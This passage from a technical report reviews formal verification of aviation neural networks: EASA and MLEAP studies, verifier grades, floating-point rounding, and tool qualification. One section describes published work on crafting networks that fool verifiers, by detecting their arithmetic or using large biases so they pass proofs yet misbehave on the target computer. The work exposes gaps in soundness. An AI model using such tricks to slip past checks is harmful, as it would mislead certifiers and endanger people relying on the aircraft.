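EASA's project summary, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, concludes that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for a set of key objectives in the concept paper. It also says that the tools need to become more scalable and more widely applicable, particularly for networks with many inputs. The report deliberately recommends no method or tool. Neither EASA's summary nor Cofer's slides discuss tool qualification.

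Cofer thinks an applicant could make the case for certification even at level A, the most critical, for networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs. This would require a full learning assurance process and a justification that the network has no unintended behaviour, which could come from formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. Complex networks, such as those that process images, "will not yet be able to satisfy these objectives". However, machine learning is most useful for images, while simple networks mostly save memory or computing time on tasks that engineers can already do another way.

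Collins also had an interest in a favourable result. According to Cofer's slides, the project positioned the company as a technology leader in formal methods for certification. But Collins made its case easy to check. Kirov and Rollini (2024) published the trained models, test data, example properties and the procedures for generating more in *Remaining Useful Life Predictor for Aircraft Equipment*. The annual verifier competition adopted the problem in 2022, and Ladner and colleagues still list it in 2026, with three networks of different sizes and three properties. The files are in ONNX and VNN-LIB, so an applicant could run PyRAT on them directly.

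Collins has since developed a method that does not rely on test points when a network has few inputs. In a talk hosted by MathWorks, the company describes dividing the whole input space into regions and using an abstract interpretation solver to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each region. Airbus did something similar with the boxes of ACAS Xu.

### Craters and heartbeats

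The MLEAP Consortium tried formal methods on public datasets before turning to aviation. It selected Saimple, ERAN and Nnenum because they were available and compatible with its cases. ERAN is an abstract interpretation tool from ETH Zurich, and Stanley Bak's Nnenum is an exact verifier for ReLU networks. The consortium described PyRAT but did not test it, and left DECOMON out of its overview of tools.

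The first network looks for craters in small grey images from the Rosetta space mission, 32 by 32 pixels each. The consortium used a heavily modified version of ERAN to analyse 1,312 images, letting every pixel change by one or two brightness levels at the same time. ERAN could prove that the decision was stable for these numbers of images:

| Abstract domain | Up to 1 level | Up to 2 levels |
|---|---|---|
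| Zonotopes | 1,129 (86%) | 72 (5%) |
| Polytopes | 1,212 (92%) | 157 (12%) |

The consortium could not tell whether the collapse at two levels was due to real instability, poor training or loose enclosures. Loose enclosures explain at least some of the collapse, since polytopes proved stability for at least 85 images where zonotopes could not. An attack stage like the one in Airobas could have helped narrow down the cause.

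The second test is more interesting because it used disturbances that a spacecraft camera might actually encounter. Gamma radiation can leave a bright streak across an image, and reflections in the lens can produce a halo. The consortium let only the affected pixels vary. These are the shares of 1,228 images that it proved stable:

| Disturbance | Maximum change in brightness levels | All images | Class 1 | Class 2 |
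|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streak | 15 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Streak | 135 | 80.6% | 94.0% | 60.6% |
| Streak | 255 | 50.3% | 67.5% | 24.6% |
| Halo | 1 | 83.6% | 97.4% | 63.0% |
| Halo | 10 | 33.4% | 45.4% | 15.4% |

At 255 levels, the pixels on the streak can take any value. For half of the images, the consortium therefore proved that no streak in that place, however bright, can change the decision. This guarantee is much more useful than stability to a change of one level in every pixel, and it was possible because a streak affects only a few dozen pixels.

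However, the proof applies to a streak in a fixed place, while the operational design domain for this case allows any number of streaks anywhere. For a single streak, engineers could probably check every position by brute force. Two of the image's 124 border pixels roughly determine a thin line across it, which gives about 7,600 lines to check per image. Two streaks give about 29 million pairs of lines, so this approach quickly becomes impractical.

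The consortium takes the difference between the classes as a sign that the network did not learn one of them properly. It also found an imbalance in its retraining experiments for LM-11. As it gradually removed training images, accuracy dropped sharply when around 10% were gone and recovered at around 12%. The images removed just before the drop mostly showed craters from directly above, while those removed just before the recovery mostly showed craters from a lower angle. The network had apparently learned two kinds of crater, and its accuracy depended on the balance between them. No verifier would have found this, because it appeared only when the consortium compared many trained networks.

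Saimple's first test on time series used a network that sorts heartbeat recordings into five classes. At the stronger of two noise levels, the consortium classified more than two thirds of the recordings in one class as unstable, though "not proved stable" would be more accurate. The result was still useful because several of the flagged recordings were mislabeled. Using a verifier to clean data doesn't require much trust in it, because a person checks each flagged recording. If the verifier is wrong, that person loses some time, but nobody relies on a false proof.

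### Object detectors and aircraft damage

Detectors are harder to analyse than classifiers because they calculate many candidate boxes and display only those with a high enough "objectness", a score for how likely the box is to contain an object. The consortium first ran Saimple on a small version of the YOLOv3 detector, which it had trained on everyday photographs to find cars and pedestrians. The images were 640 by 640 pixels, and the noise covered 1% to 15% of each image. Analysing each image took 15 to 75 minutes. The consortium did not report how many boxes were stable.

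Saimple computed bounds for the hidden boxes too, so its output could exceed several hundred gigabytes. The consortium suggests filtering boxes by either the upper or the lower bound on their objectness. A box always appears if its lower bound is above the display threshold, and never appears if its upper bound is below it. Keeping only the boxes that always appear would discard those that appear for some disturbed images but not others, which engineers need to know about.

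The aviation case was a YOLOv5 network, with more than 21 million weights and constants, that detects damage in photographs of aircraft to help maintenance inspectors. The original network used SiLU, a smooth activation function whose output takes a lot of computation to bound. To speed up the analysis on the project's server, the consortium replaced SiLU with LeakyReLU, which keeps positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, and retrained the network.

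This produced a very different detector. The consortium gives these average precisions for the two damage classes, on a small test set:

| Network | dent_al | dent_lb |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with SiLU | 52.1% | 66.9% |
| Retrained, with LeakyReLU | 80.1% | 14.6% |

The consortium then randomly chose 48 photographs in which the retrained network drew 105 boxes, 61 of them with the correct class. It let each pixel in and around a box change by up to one level. Testing every possible image is impossible, because a patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 3²⁵⁰⁰ versions if each pixel can go up by one level, go down by one or stay the same.

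Saimple proved all the boxes stable, including the 44 incorrect ones. A stability proof therefore doesn't show that a detector is right, only that it won't change its mind. The published results for one photograph also show that some boxes were much closer to the limit than others:

| Box | Range of class confidence | Range of objectness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99727 to 0.99728 | 0.9296 to 0.9297 |
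| 2 | 0.99739 (no change) | 0.7836 to 0.7837 |
| 3 | 0.99462 to 0.99468 | 0.4477 to 0.4616 |

The third box's objectness range is more than 100 times as wide as those of the other two. If the display threshold were 0.45, Saimple could not guarantee that this box would appear in every disturbed image, although its class is not in doubt. The consortium noticed a similar pattern across the sample, where the ranges for boxes below 0.5 were about two orders of magnitude wider than for boxes above 0.9. It wants further study to confirm this pattern.

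The claim also covers only boxes that the detector drew on the undisturbed photograph, so it doesn't rule out new ones, which would be false alarms here. The published ranges don't cover the boxes' positions. Airbus and ONERA had to bound all four edges of the box in their runway study because a landing system depends on them. The position matters less for an inspector who only needs to know where to look.

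For larger disturbances, Saimple's enclosures became too loose to give a meaningful result. The consortium concluded that networks of this size need a better compromise between precision and speed. As with the runway detector, the disturbances covered by the proofs are far smaller than ordinary changes in light, so the proofs don't yet establish much about how the network would behave in the conditions in which inspectors would work.

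To assess robustness under LM-13, the consortium measured the detector's performance on 522 images with added blur, noise and brightness. Performance fell sharply under all of them, although one damage class held up better against some disturbances than the other. These tests used the original SiLU network, while the proofs concern the retrained one, so neither set of results can fill the gaps in the other. If an applicant changes the activation function to make verification possible, the changed network must be the one used in operation, in this case by inspectors.

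### Speech recognition

The second aviation case was a system that transcribes air traffic controllers' speech. The consortium used two kinds of model, Kaldi and Wav2Vec. It tried formal analysis on Wav2Vec, whose larger version has 317 million parameters, and called this a world first.

The test allowed the amplitude to vary slightly at every instant of a recording, and Saimple computed the relevance of each instant to each word in the transcript. For a correctly transcribed phrase, the parts of the recording relevant to a word were not always where the word was spoken. This is partly normal, since Wav2Vec uses the context of a word to recognise it. In another recording, Wav2Vec transcribed "I report when ready" as "and report when ready", and the wrong word depended on a larger part of the recording than the consortium had expected. The consortium admits that nobody can yet interpret such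 results properly or use them to improve a model.

The consortium also increased the noise step by step, from 0.00001 to 0.008, to find the level at which the model's stability on the words "thank you" could no longer be proved. The hardware reached its limit before that point, so all the results were stable. The experiment gives a lower bound on the noise the model can tolerate for two words in one recording, but no estimate for speech in general.

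It is also unclear how Saimple analysed the model. EASA's slides describe Wav2Vec as based on transformers, which multiply together values that all depend on the input. Such products are hard to enclose tightly. The consortium's list of architectures that Saimple supports does not include transformers, and the available material on the experiment does not describe the enclosures. An authority would need that description before giving the results any weight.

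Formal analysis was not possible for other questions about speech. The consortium tested faster speech by shortening 3,595 recordings step by step, and both models performed fairly well until about the middle of the scale. It tested accents on recordings by German, Swiss German and Swiss French speakers, and on these Kaldi had an average word error rate of about 0.9, or nine errors for every ten words spoken. To prove anything about a Swiss French accent, a verifier would need a definition of the set of all recordings with that accent, and no one knows how to define this set with ranges of amplitudes.

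LM-11 was also impractical, because the project's graphics card had too little memory to train the large Wav2Vec model and the consortium estimated that a single training run on the CPU would take 2,000 days. A smaller version took ten hours to train but had a word error rate of about 1, compared with 0.35 for the model it started from. The consortium warns that if EASA asks for repeated retraining of models this large, an auditor might need access to the applicant's computers or equally expensive ones.

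### ACAS Xu

The third aviation case was ACAS Xu, for which the consortium used Nnenum instead of Saimple. Nnenum follows whole sets of inputs through the network and splits them wherever a ReLU could be either on or off, so it can give exact answers for these small networks. Of the ten standard properties the consortium checked, seven held for all the networks they apply to. Nnenum refuted properties 2, 7 and 8, finding 35 counterexamples to property 2 alone.

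The consortium nevertheless concluded that the networks almost automatically satisfy LM-12 because they respond linearly to their inputs. This argument is weak because a ReLU network is only piecewise linear, and the pieces can be very steep. For example, y = 1000·ReLU(x) rises by 10 when x rises from 0 to 0.01. Even where the costs change slowly, a tiny change in the input can change the advisory if two costs are nearly equal.

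For LM-13, the consortium reasoned that edge cases need no separate treatment because the ACAS Xu domain is small and clearly bounded, so a proof over the whole domain covers its edges. This is correct in principle, but Nnenum's results are not such a proof, because three of the ten properties failed and the ten together specify only part of what the networks should do. Property 7 may itself be wrong, since the official ACAS Xu tables violate it too.

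The consortium describes the safety requirement for ACAS Xu as keeping the two aircraft apart over multiple steps, but each of the ten properties concerns a single decision. Bak and Tran found collisions with the early networks, which shows how much this difference matters. The MLEAP results are therefore good evidence that a verifier can determine whether properties of single decisions hold, but weak evidence that the networks are safe.

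The consortium also found that when Nnenum refutes a property, it returns a counterexample but doesn't map which parts of the input space are safe. Engineers would need such a map to build a fallback like Airbus's safety net, and would have to run Nnenum box by box to get it.

### Grades for ten tools

The best-known part of the robustness chapter for anyone choosing a verifier is probably its table of grades. For each tool and property, the consortium gave "++", "+" or "N/A". These are the four columns in which the tools differ most:

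| Tool | Stability of the trained model | Stability of the inference model | Relevance | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saimple | ++ | ++ | ++ | + |
| PyRAT | ++ | + | N/A | + |
| ERAN | ++ | + | N/A | + |
| Marabou | + | + | N/A | + |
| MIPVerify | + | + | N/A | no grade |
| DNNV | + | + | N/A | + |
| ReluVal | ++ | + | N/A | + |
| Nnenum | N/A | N/A | N/A | ++ |
| α,β-CROWN | ++ | + | N/A | + |
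| Saver | + | N/A | N/A | N/A |

Saimple has the most top grades. It is the only tool graded "++" for the inference model and the only one with any grade for relevance. Four other tools share its top grade for the trained model.

The consortium says it based the grades on each tool's ability to use the underlying method, its documentation and "our general knowledge of the tool". It ran only three of the ten tools. Numalis, which makes the highest-graded tool, led the robustness work, and its founder, Arnault Ioualalen, co-wrote the report. Numalis therefore took part in grading its own product, which it knew better than the other nine.

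Some of the grades are hard to explain from the report. A separate table of methods gives abstract interpretation "++" for the robustness of the inference model. PyRAT and ERAN both use abstract interpretation but get only "+" for the inference model, while Saimple gets "++". The consortium gives no reason for the difference. If Saimple has a real advantage, it would have to come from how the tool handles converted networks and computer arithmetic, and the consortium's description of Saimple mentions neither. DNNV's grades are also odd, because it is a framework that passes problems to other verifiers, so its abilities depend on theirs.

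The consortium also says that Saimple and PyRAT scale best because they can process networks with tens of millions of weights and constants, but it gives no measurements comparing them with the other tools. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled clearly more problems on large image classifiers than PyRAT did. The YOLOv5 and Wav2Vec experiments show that Saimple can process large networks. But a tool that can process a network may still be unable to prove anything useful about it, as the looser YOLOv5 results show. A fairer measure of scale would be the largest disturbance that each tool can prove harmless within a fixed time.

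In the report, Numalis also openly describes Saimple's failures on larger disturbances, its huge output files and the hardware limits it ran into. The report credits Nnenum with better results on reachability. It finds that, in general, formal methods give useful results only if engineers can specify the disturbance precisely and it does not affect every input at once. This finding agrees with the crater experiments and is a better guide for an applicant than the grades. None of the seven columns in the full table concerns tool qualification, so a "++" does not indicate whether a tool could be qualified.

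### The reports' standing and EASA's later guidance

EASA co-wrote the ForMuLA report, so it has more authority than the MLEAP report. Even so, Cofer calls formal methods an "anticipated" means of compliance, meaning that EASA expects them to be acceptable for showing that an applicant has met an objective. This is not approval of any particular proof. The MLEAP report opens with a disclaimer that it expresses the contractor's opinion, does not necessarily reflect EASA's views and should not be relied upon as a commitment by the agency. An applicant therefore can't cite its table of grades as EASA's assessment of Saimple or PyRAT.

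Both projects influenced Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024. EASA linked ForMuLA's findings to objectives in that issue and says it used preliminary results from MLEAP's interim report to enrich the draft. But the interim report, from May 2023, mostly reviewed existing research, selected methods and described the aviation cases. MLEAP's final report, with the full set of experiments and tool grades, is dated 28 May 2024, two months after Issue 2, so the results on YOLOv5, Wav2Vec and ACAS Xu probably had little or no effect on that issue.

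The MLEAP consortium presented its interim results in June 2023 to the joint committee that is writing ED-324. When the final report appeared, EASA said that the findings would provide crucial support for its rulemaking task on AI and its work with EUROCAE. The first proposal under the rulemaking task followed in November 2025. The survey *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (September 2024) gave the end of 2027 as the date for the task and the end of 2025 for guidance on advanced automation. EASA published that guidance as a draft in June 2026, about half a year late.

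An applicant could cite ForMuLA and MLEAP to support using formal proof for LM-12, but would have to set the acceptable level of stability under LM-02 with little help from either. The disturbances in MLEAP's experiments were mostly as large as the tools could handle or, as with the streaks, as large as the pixel values allowed, but an authority would want to know how large such disturbances are in service.

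## Rounding error and the arithmetic each proof refers to

Besides setting an acceptable level of stability, an applicant has to specify which arithmetic a proof covers. There are three possible claims:

- Real arithmetic: the property holds for the mathematical function F, with no rounding at all.
- Floating point in any order: the property holds for a computer that rounds after every operation, whatever order it adds the numbers in.
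- The inference model on its hardware: the property holds for the actual program and processor on the aircraft.

Only the claim about the inference model applies to what runs on the aircraft. A proof in real arithmetic does not establish that claim, but a proof that holds for any order of the arithmetic operations does, though only if the aircraft's computer performs the same multiplications and additions and follows the usual rounding rules.

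### Two sums in 32-bit arithmetic

Training software usually uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring numbers are 2⁻²³ (about 0.00000012) apart. Between 2²⁴ (16,777,216) and 2²⁵, they are 2 apart. After each operation, the computer rounds the exact result to the nearest of these numbers. If two are equally near, it picks the one whose last binary digit is zero.

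Suppose the largest value a network's output y can take is 1 + 2⁻²⁴, and the requirement is y ≤ 1. The requirement is false. But in single precision, 1 + 2⁻²⁴ lies exactly halfway between 1 and the next representable number, 1 + 2⁻²³, and the default rounding rule rounds it to 1. A verifier that computes its upper bound in single precision without accounting for rounding error therefore gets 1 and reports the requirement as proved.

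Directed rounding prevents this error by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. Here the verifier gets 1 + 2⁻²³, which is above 1, so it cannot report a proof. Solvers for systems of equations and inequalities have long used this technique, but according to *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, few neural network verifiers account for rounding rigorously.

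However, directed rounding does not guarantee that a proof covers the running network. Take the sum y = 2²⁴ + 1 + 1, which is 2²⁴ + 2 in real arithmetic. A computer that adds from left to right first gets 2²⁴ + 1, which is halfway between two 32-bit floating-point numbers and rounds to 2²⁴. Adding the second 1 gives 2²⁴ again. A computer that adds the two ones first gets 2²⁴ + 2. The requirement y > 2²⁴ therefore holds in real arithmetic but fails on the computer that adds from left to right.

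Slides on joint work by the University of Szeged and the car-parts maker Continental (Continental (2026)) show what directed rounding does to such a sum. They use 64-bit numbers, but the same thing happens with 32 bits:

| Order of addition | Result on the computer | Bounds with directed rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2²⁴ + 1) + 1 | 2²⁴ | 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2²⁴ | 2²⁴ + 2 | exactly 2²⁴ + 2 |

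Both pairs of bounds contain the true sum, so both are correct in real arithmetic. But if the verifier adds the ones first and the aircraft's computer adds from left to right, its output falls outside the verifier's bounds.

### PyRAT's sound mode

PyRAT's optional sound mode uses directed rounding to compute, for every operation, two floating-point numbers that enclose the exact result. Lemesle and colleagues describe the mode as sound with respect to real arithmetic. Its proofs generally don't cover a network running in floating point, although the PyRAT team's competition entries call the mode's guarantee floating-point soundness, which readers could easily take to mean that they do. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, distinguishes rounding in the verifier's calculations from rounding in the network, and lists PyRAT's method as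 a remedy for rounding in the verifier.

Boxes can sometimes cover both. If PyRAT performs the same operations as the network, in the same order and with the same precision, then each rounded value in the network lies between PyRAT's rounded bounds. Zonotopes don't have this advantage, because they cancel terms that the running network computes separately. Consider a network with

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x), y = h₁ − h₂

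where x lies between 2 and 2²⁴. Both ReLUs are always on, so a zonotope cancels x and gives y = 1. Every step of this calculation is exact even in 32 bits, so directed rounding changes nothing. But when the network runs at x = 2²⁴, it rounds x + 1 to 2²⁴ and outputs 0. A proof that y is at least 1 would be correct in real arithmetic and wrong for the running network.

On a GPU, PyRAT cannot protect even against its own rounding errors, because it cannot change the direction in which the hardware rounds. Lemesle and colleagues don't report how much the mode slows the analysis on a CPU, so an applicant with a large image network would have to test whether it is still practical there.

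### The arithmetic of DECOMON and Saimple

DECOMON's bounds are the outputs of a Keras model, so they use the arithmetic of the Keras backend, normally 32-bit floating point with rounding to nearest. The release notes up to version 0.2.1, as listed by Ecosyste.ms, mention neither directed rounding nor a safety margin in its place. One change in version 0.1.0 relaxed the precision required in the tests' numerical comparisons. This is common in numerical software, but it probably allows a bound to pass the tests when it is slightly on the wrong side of the true value.

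Release notes are not conclusive evidence about the code, but Airbus publishes the code, so an applicant could check it. Unless that check finds some protection against rounding error, it is safest to assume that DECOMON could wrongly prove y ≤ 1 when the true maximum is 1 + 2⁻²⁴. Running DECOMON with 64-bit numbers would be a sensible precaution because it would make each rounding error about 500 million times smaller, but it would not make the bounds sound.

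Neither Numalis's public descriptions of Saimple nor the description in the MLEAP report specifies which arithmetic the tool's proofs refer to or how the tool rounds. Numalis's founders have published research on rounding error, so they have probably considered the question, but an authority would need more evidence than that.

If Saimple's ranges leave out rounding error in the network, the aircraft-damage detector's actual outputs could fall outside them. In the published experiment, some of the ranges for class confidence were only about 0.00001 wide, just ten times the difference reported in the ANITI slides between the outputs of the ACETONE code generator and those of the training software.

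### Verdicts that rounding made wrong

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, deliberately looked for false proofs. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the network into a mixed-integer program and solves it with Gurobi. Their networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), and they started from 32 images in each dataset that MIPVerify had proved robust. They then did the following for each image:

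1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted disturbance that brought the network closest to changing its decision.
3. They added random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixels, staying within the permitted range, until the running network changed its decision.

They repeated the search for five ways of computing the convolutions in PyTorch, all with the same weights. The table shows for how many of the 32 images they found a counterexample to MIPVerify's proof:

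| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

In total, MIPVerify was wrong in 82 of 320 cases. It was wrong most often with the Winograd algorithm, which rearranges a convolution to save multiplications, because that algorithm rounds less accurately. The result is relevant to Airobas because its exact stage also relies on Gurobi. Airbus could add directed rounding to DECOMON's bounds, but that would not protect a proof from Gurobi against rounding error.

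CROWN, the method DECOMON uses by default, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are too loose for cases so close to the limit. Jia and Rinard therefore built a network designed to make CROWN give a false proof. One of the network's two output scores is fixed at 0.0000001, and the other comes from a neuron that is always off in real arithmetic, but only by a small margin. CROWN, like many verifiers, saves time by merging layers whose ReLUs are always on, so its calculation differs from the network's. It reported that the neuron never switches on and that the decision is therefore stable. When the network ran, rounding errors switched the neuron on and changed the decision in all five implementations.

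The researchers in Szeged and at Continental also built networks that detect which arithmetic they are running in. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, for example, gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The sum in the earlier table detects the order of addition in a similar way. A saboteur can use such sums to make a network behave well under the verifier's arithmetic and badly on the target computer. The researchers presented these results in 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference. They have since announced a verifier designed to cover any order of addition, and say it is the only one that can bound the outputs of these networks correctly.

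An aircraft maker that buys its networks from a supplier should consider sabotage, but it is not the main worry for one that trains its own. Sabotaged networks are mainly useful for showing that a tool's guarantee has a gap. They don't show how often an honest applicant would encounter that gap.

### Do ordinary networks need more than a margin?

One could reasonably argue that rounding errors in ordinary trained networks are tiny, so proving each property with a small margin should be enough. For instance, an engineer who needs an output below 1,500 could prove that it stays below 1,499.

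Earlier evidence on this reply is mixed. Jia and Rinard had to darken their images to get so close to the limit. But Jin and colleagues, in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), found counterexamples for unaltered test images, within the distance for which a certifier had declared them robust. According to Murray, rounding in the certifier's own calculations had made that distance slightly too large. Directed rounding should prevent this kind of failure.

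Murray tested the reply more directly, using a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and so makes no rounding errors of its own. Murray had earlier helped to develop this certifier, and its code is formally verified. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between two scores can shrink as the input changes. If the winning class leads every other class by more than Lε, no disturbance of size ε can change the decision in real arithmetic.

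Murray first searched for false certificates at any disturbance size and found 30 for each of three networks, all for disturbances between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the sizes researchers normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on every certified test image found no counterexample among ordinary 8-bit images. The reply held up for these networks because the certifier's bounds were loose enough, and most images passed by a large enough margin, to absorb the rounding.

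Murray then changed only the biases, the constants that the network adds in each layer. In the MNIST network, every neuron in the last hidden layer got an extra 1,000,000, and the output layer subtracted the resulting contribution again. In real arithmetic this makes almost no difference. But near 1,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the network loses small differences between images before it reaches the subtraction. Murray did the same to the other two networks with somewhat larger constants:

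| Network | Certificates refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

These are minimum numbers, since the attack may have missed some counterexamples. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%, so an accuracy test would not have raised suspicion. A verifier that works in real arithmetic cannot tell the two versions apart either. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce biases this large, but engineers who rely on a margin should calculate how large the rounding errors can get in their network.

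### What a proven margin costs

Such a calculation is possible without knowing the order of addition. For a sum of n products wᵢzᵢ, the rounding error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · Σ|wᵢzᵢ|

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. There is also a minute extra term for results very close to zero. For 2²⁴ + 1 + 1, treated as three products with weights of 1, the limit is just over 3, and the actual error when adding from left to right is 2. The formula adds up the sizes of the products and ignores their signs, so it also picks up the altered biases. Large numbers that cancel each other contribute nothing to the result but a lot to the possible error.

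Murray carries these limits through the layers and requires the winning class to lead by more than

Lε + E₁ + E₂

E₁ bounds the rounding error at the original input, and E₂ at any perturbed input. Both are necessary because the Lipschitz constant applies only to the network in real arithmetic, while the computer rounds at both inputs. Murray also has to show that no number in the network becomes too large for the format. The resulting certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches.

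The margin costs some true certificates as well. Murray reduced the loss by running each network once more in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how large its internal values and errors really were. These are the shares of test inputs certified in each case:

| Task | Real arithmetic | Worst-case margin | Margin with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
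| HIGGS (particle physics data) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses the most because rounding errors grow with the size of the whole input, while the certified disturbance is only about 1/207 of that size. Another network with the same architecture, where the disturbance is about 1/35 of the input's size, loses only 1.16 percentage points.

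This is a problem for the runway studies because CROWN's proofs covered white noise of 0.0004, less than a thousandth of a typical pixel value of 0.5, and a proven margin for rounding error could use up most of that. Murray's method also doesn't yet cover convolutional networks like the runway detector. For the network that locates key points on the runway, the proofs for all test images allowed noise of only 0.00000001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a 32-bit floating-point number can't represent a change that small in any pixel brighter than 1/8. A proof in real arithmetic about such a small disturbance is almost no evidence about the running network.

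The way a tool accounts for rounding also affects how much it can prove. ERAN, which the MLEAP consortium used on crater images, can include the network's rounding errors in its bounds. Murray ran ERAN's GPU version on five image networks in 32-bit arithmetic. It proved that 90.46% of the MNIST test images were correctly classified and robust, but at most 0.02% of the test images for each of the other four networks. ERAN adds an allowance for every product, and these allowances build up through the layers, whereas Murray adds one total to the gap between the scores. PyRAT's sound mode may lose precision in a similar way on large networks, but Lemesle and colleagues publish no comparison of its results with and without the mode.

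### The program on the aircraft

Even a proof that covers any order of addition depends on assumptions about the computer. Some processors, for example, replace extremely small numbers with zero or combine a multiplication and an addition into one step with a single rounding. Winograd convolutions perform different operations from standard convolutions. An applicant would need to extend the proof to these cases or keep them out of the inference model.

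The file that engineers give to the verifier doesn't fully specify how the network's arithmetic will be carried out. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that ONNX and similar formats leave out many implementation details. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking neural network computations, notes that the order of operations on a GPU may even change between runs. An aircraft computer that runs fixed, sequential C code is easier to deal with, because engineers can specify the order and check that the compiler preserves it. Quantised networks avoid most of the problem by using integers.

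In principle, an applicant could verify the C code itself instead of the mathematical model. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 weights and constants. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Verifying the code of an entire ACAS Xu network is therefore not yet feasible. It is more realistic to prove the property in real arithmetic with a margin, and to prove separately that the onboard program's output stays within that margin of the mathematical function.

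Some properties, such as monotonicity, leave no margin for rounding error. Softsign, the activation function that Ducoffe says is common in SCADE networks, divides x by |x| + 1. In real arithmetic its output always rises with x, but Manino and colleagues show that this fails in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. For x = 15, the computer gets 15/16 = 0.9375. For x = 15.00000286, it rounds the denominator up to about 16.00000381, so the denominator grows by more than the numerator and the result falls to about 0.93749994.

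Airbus's rule that worse brakes must never shorten the predicted braking distance could fail in the same way, even for a network that a verifier has proved monotonic in real arithmetic. A drop in the last digit would not endanger an aircraft, but it would make the claim in the certification file false. Engineers could avoid this by allowing a small tolerance in the requirement, such as a one-centimetre drop in the predicted distance, and then proving that rounding cannot cause a larger drop.

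## What the makers document and what a qualification file would need

An applicant who relies on a verifier has to submit both the proofs and documents about the tool. Under DO-330, the tool's user writes some of these documents, and at the stricter levels the maker has to supply others. DO-333 also requires an argument that the method is sound. CEA-List, Airbus and Numalis have each published different parts of this material.

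### Six items and their purpose

For a network verifier, the file would need at least:

- operational requirements, which state what the tool must do in this project, so that a reviewer can judge whether it can replace the activity in question
- a description of the method with a soundness argument, which gives the reason to believe a proof about infinitely many inputs
- tests against the operational requirements, which show that the installed program behaves as described
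- known limits, which keep engineers from using the tool on networks or hardware that the soundness argument doesn't cover
- a fixed version, which ties the proofs to the program that the team tested
- a record of problems, which lets the applicant check whether a newly discovered fault affects proofs already in the file

Operational requirements depend on the project, so a general product description cannot replace them. For the ACAS Xu study, one requirement might be that PyRAT returns "True" only if the table permits the network's advisory everywhere in a given box over the network's five inputs. This requirement would apply to int8 networks that use only the listed operations.

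The tests need problems with known answers. The absolute-value network from the first section would work well, since for inputs between −1 and 1, y ≤ 1 is true and y ≤ 0.999 is false. A tool that reports the second property as proved has a serious fault. Returning "unknown" for the first is safe, but the tool may then fail a separate requirement on how often it must reach an answer.

Passing tests are weak evidence of soundness, even in large numbers. PyRAT gave 1,586 proofs in the 2026 competition, and nobody showed any of them to be false. Even if all of them were correct and the problems were a random sample of those an applicant would pose, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of false proofs would be about 0.19%. At that rate, the more than 34 million proved boxes in the larger ACAS Xu problem could include about 65,000 false proofs, which the soundness argument has to rule out.

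### Published methods and their gaps

Of the three makers, CEA-List has published the fullest description of its method. Lemesle and colleagues give formulas for PyRAT's main enclosures and explain why a chain of correct enclosures leads to a correct answer. They don't prove each formula separately, so a reviewer would have to do that. The effort is worthwhile because the November 2024 version of their paper contains mistakes.

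One mistake is in the enclosure for rounding to integers, which the int8 ACAS Xu networks need. The formula appears in two forms that should be equal, but the second is centred 0.5 higher. If x lies between 2.3 and 2.7, it rounds to 2 or 3. The first form gives a range of 1.8 to 3.2, which contains both results. The second gives 2.3 to 3.7, which leaves out 2 and could lead to a false proof.

The other mistake is in the procedure for splitting on ReLUs. It starts with an empty list of problems, works until the list is empty and then returns "True". A program that followed it literally would report every property as proved without analysing the network.

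Both are probably misprints. If PyRAT's code contained the splitting mistake, the tool would have given many wrong answers in the annual competition. The rounding formula is harder to check because the code is closed, so an applicant should ask CEA-List which form PyRAT uses.

For DECOMON, an applicant could cite the published soundness theorem for CROWN. But Airbus says DECOMON also improves on existing methods for forward propagation. The theorem doesn't cover those changes, so the applicant would have to argue their soundness from the code.

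Numalis has not published the shapes or formulas that Saimple uses, so outsiders can't check them for mistakes of this kind. The task may also be larger than for the other two tools, because Numalis lists random forests and decision trees among the models that Saimple supports. A decision tree's output jumps whenever an input crosses a threshold, and a soundness argument for neural network layers wouldn't cover those jumps. An applicant who only verifies neural networks could, however, exclude trees in the operational requirements.

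### Tests, versions and known faults

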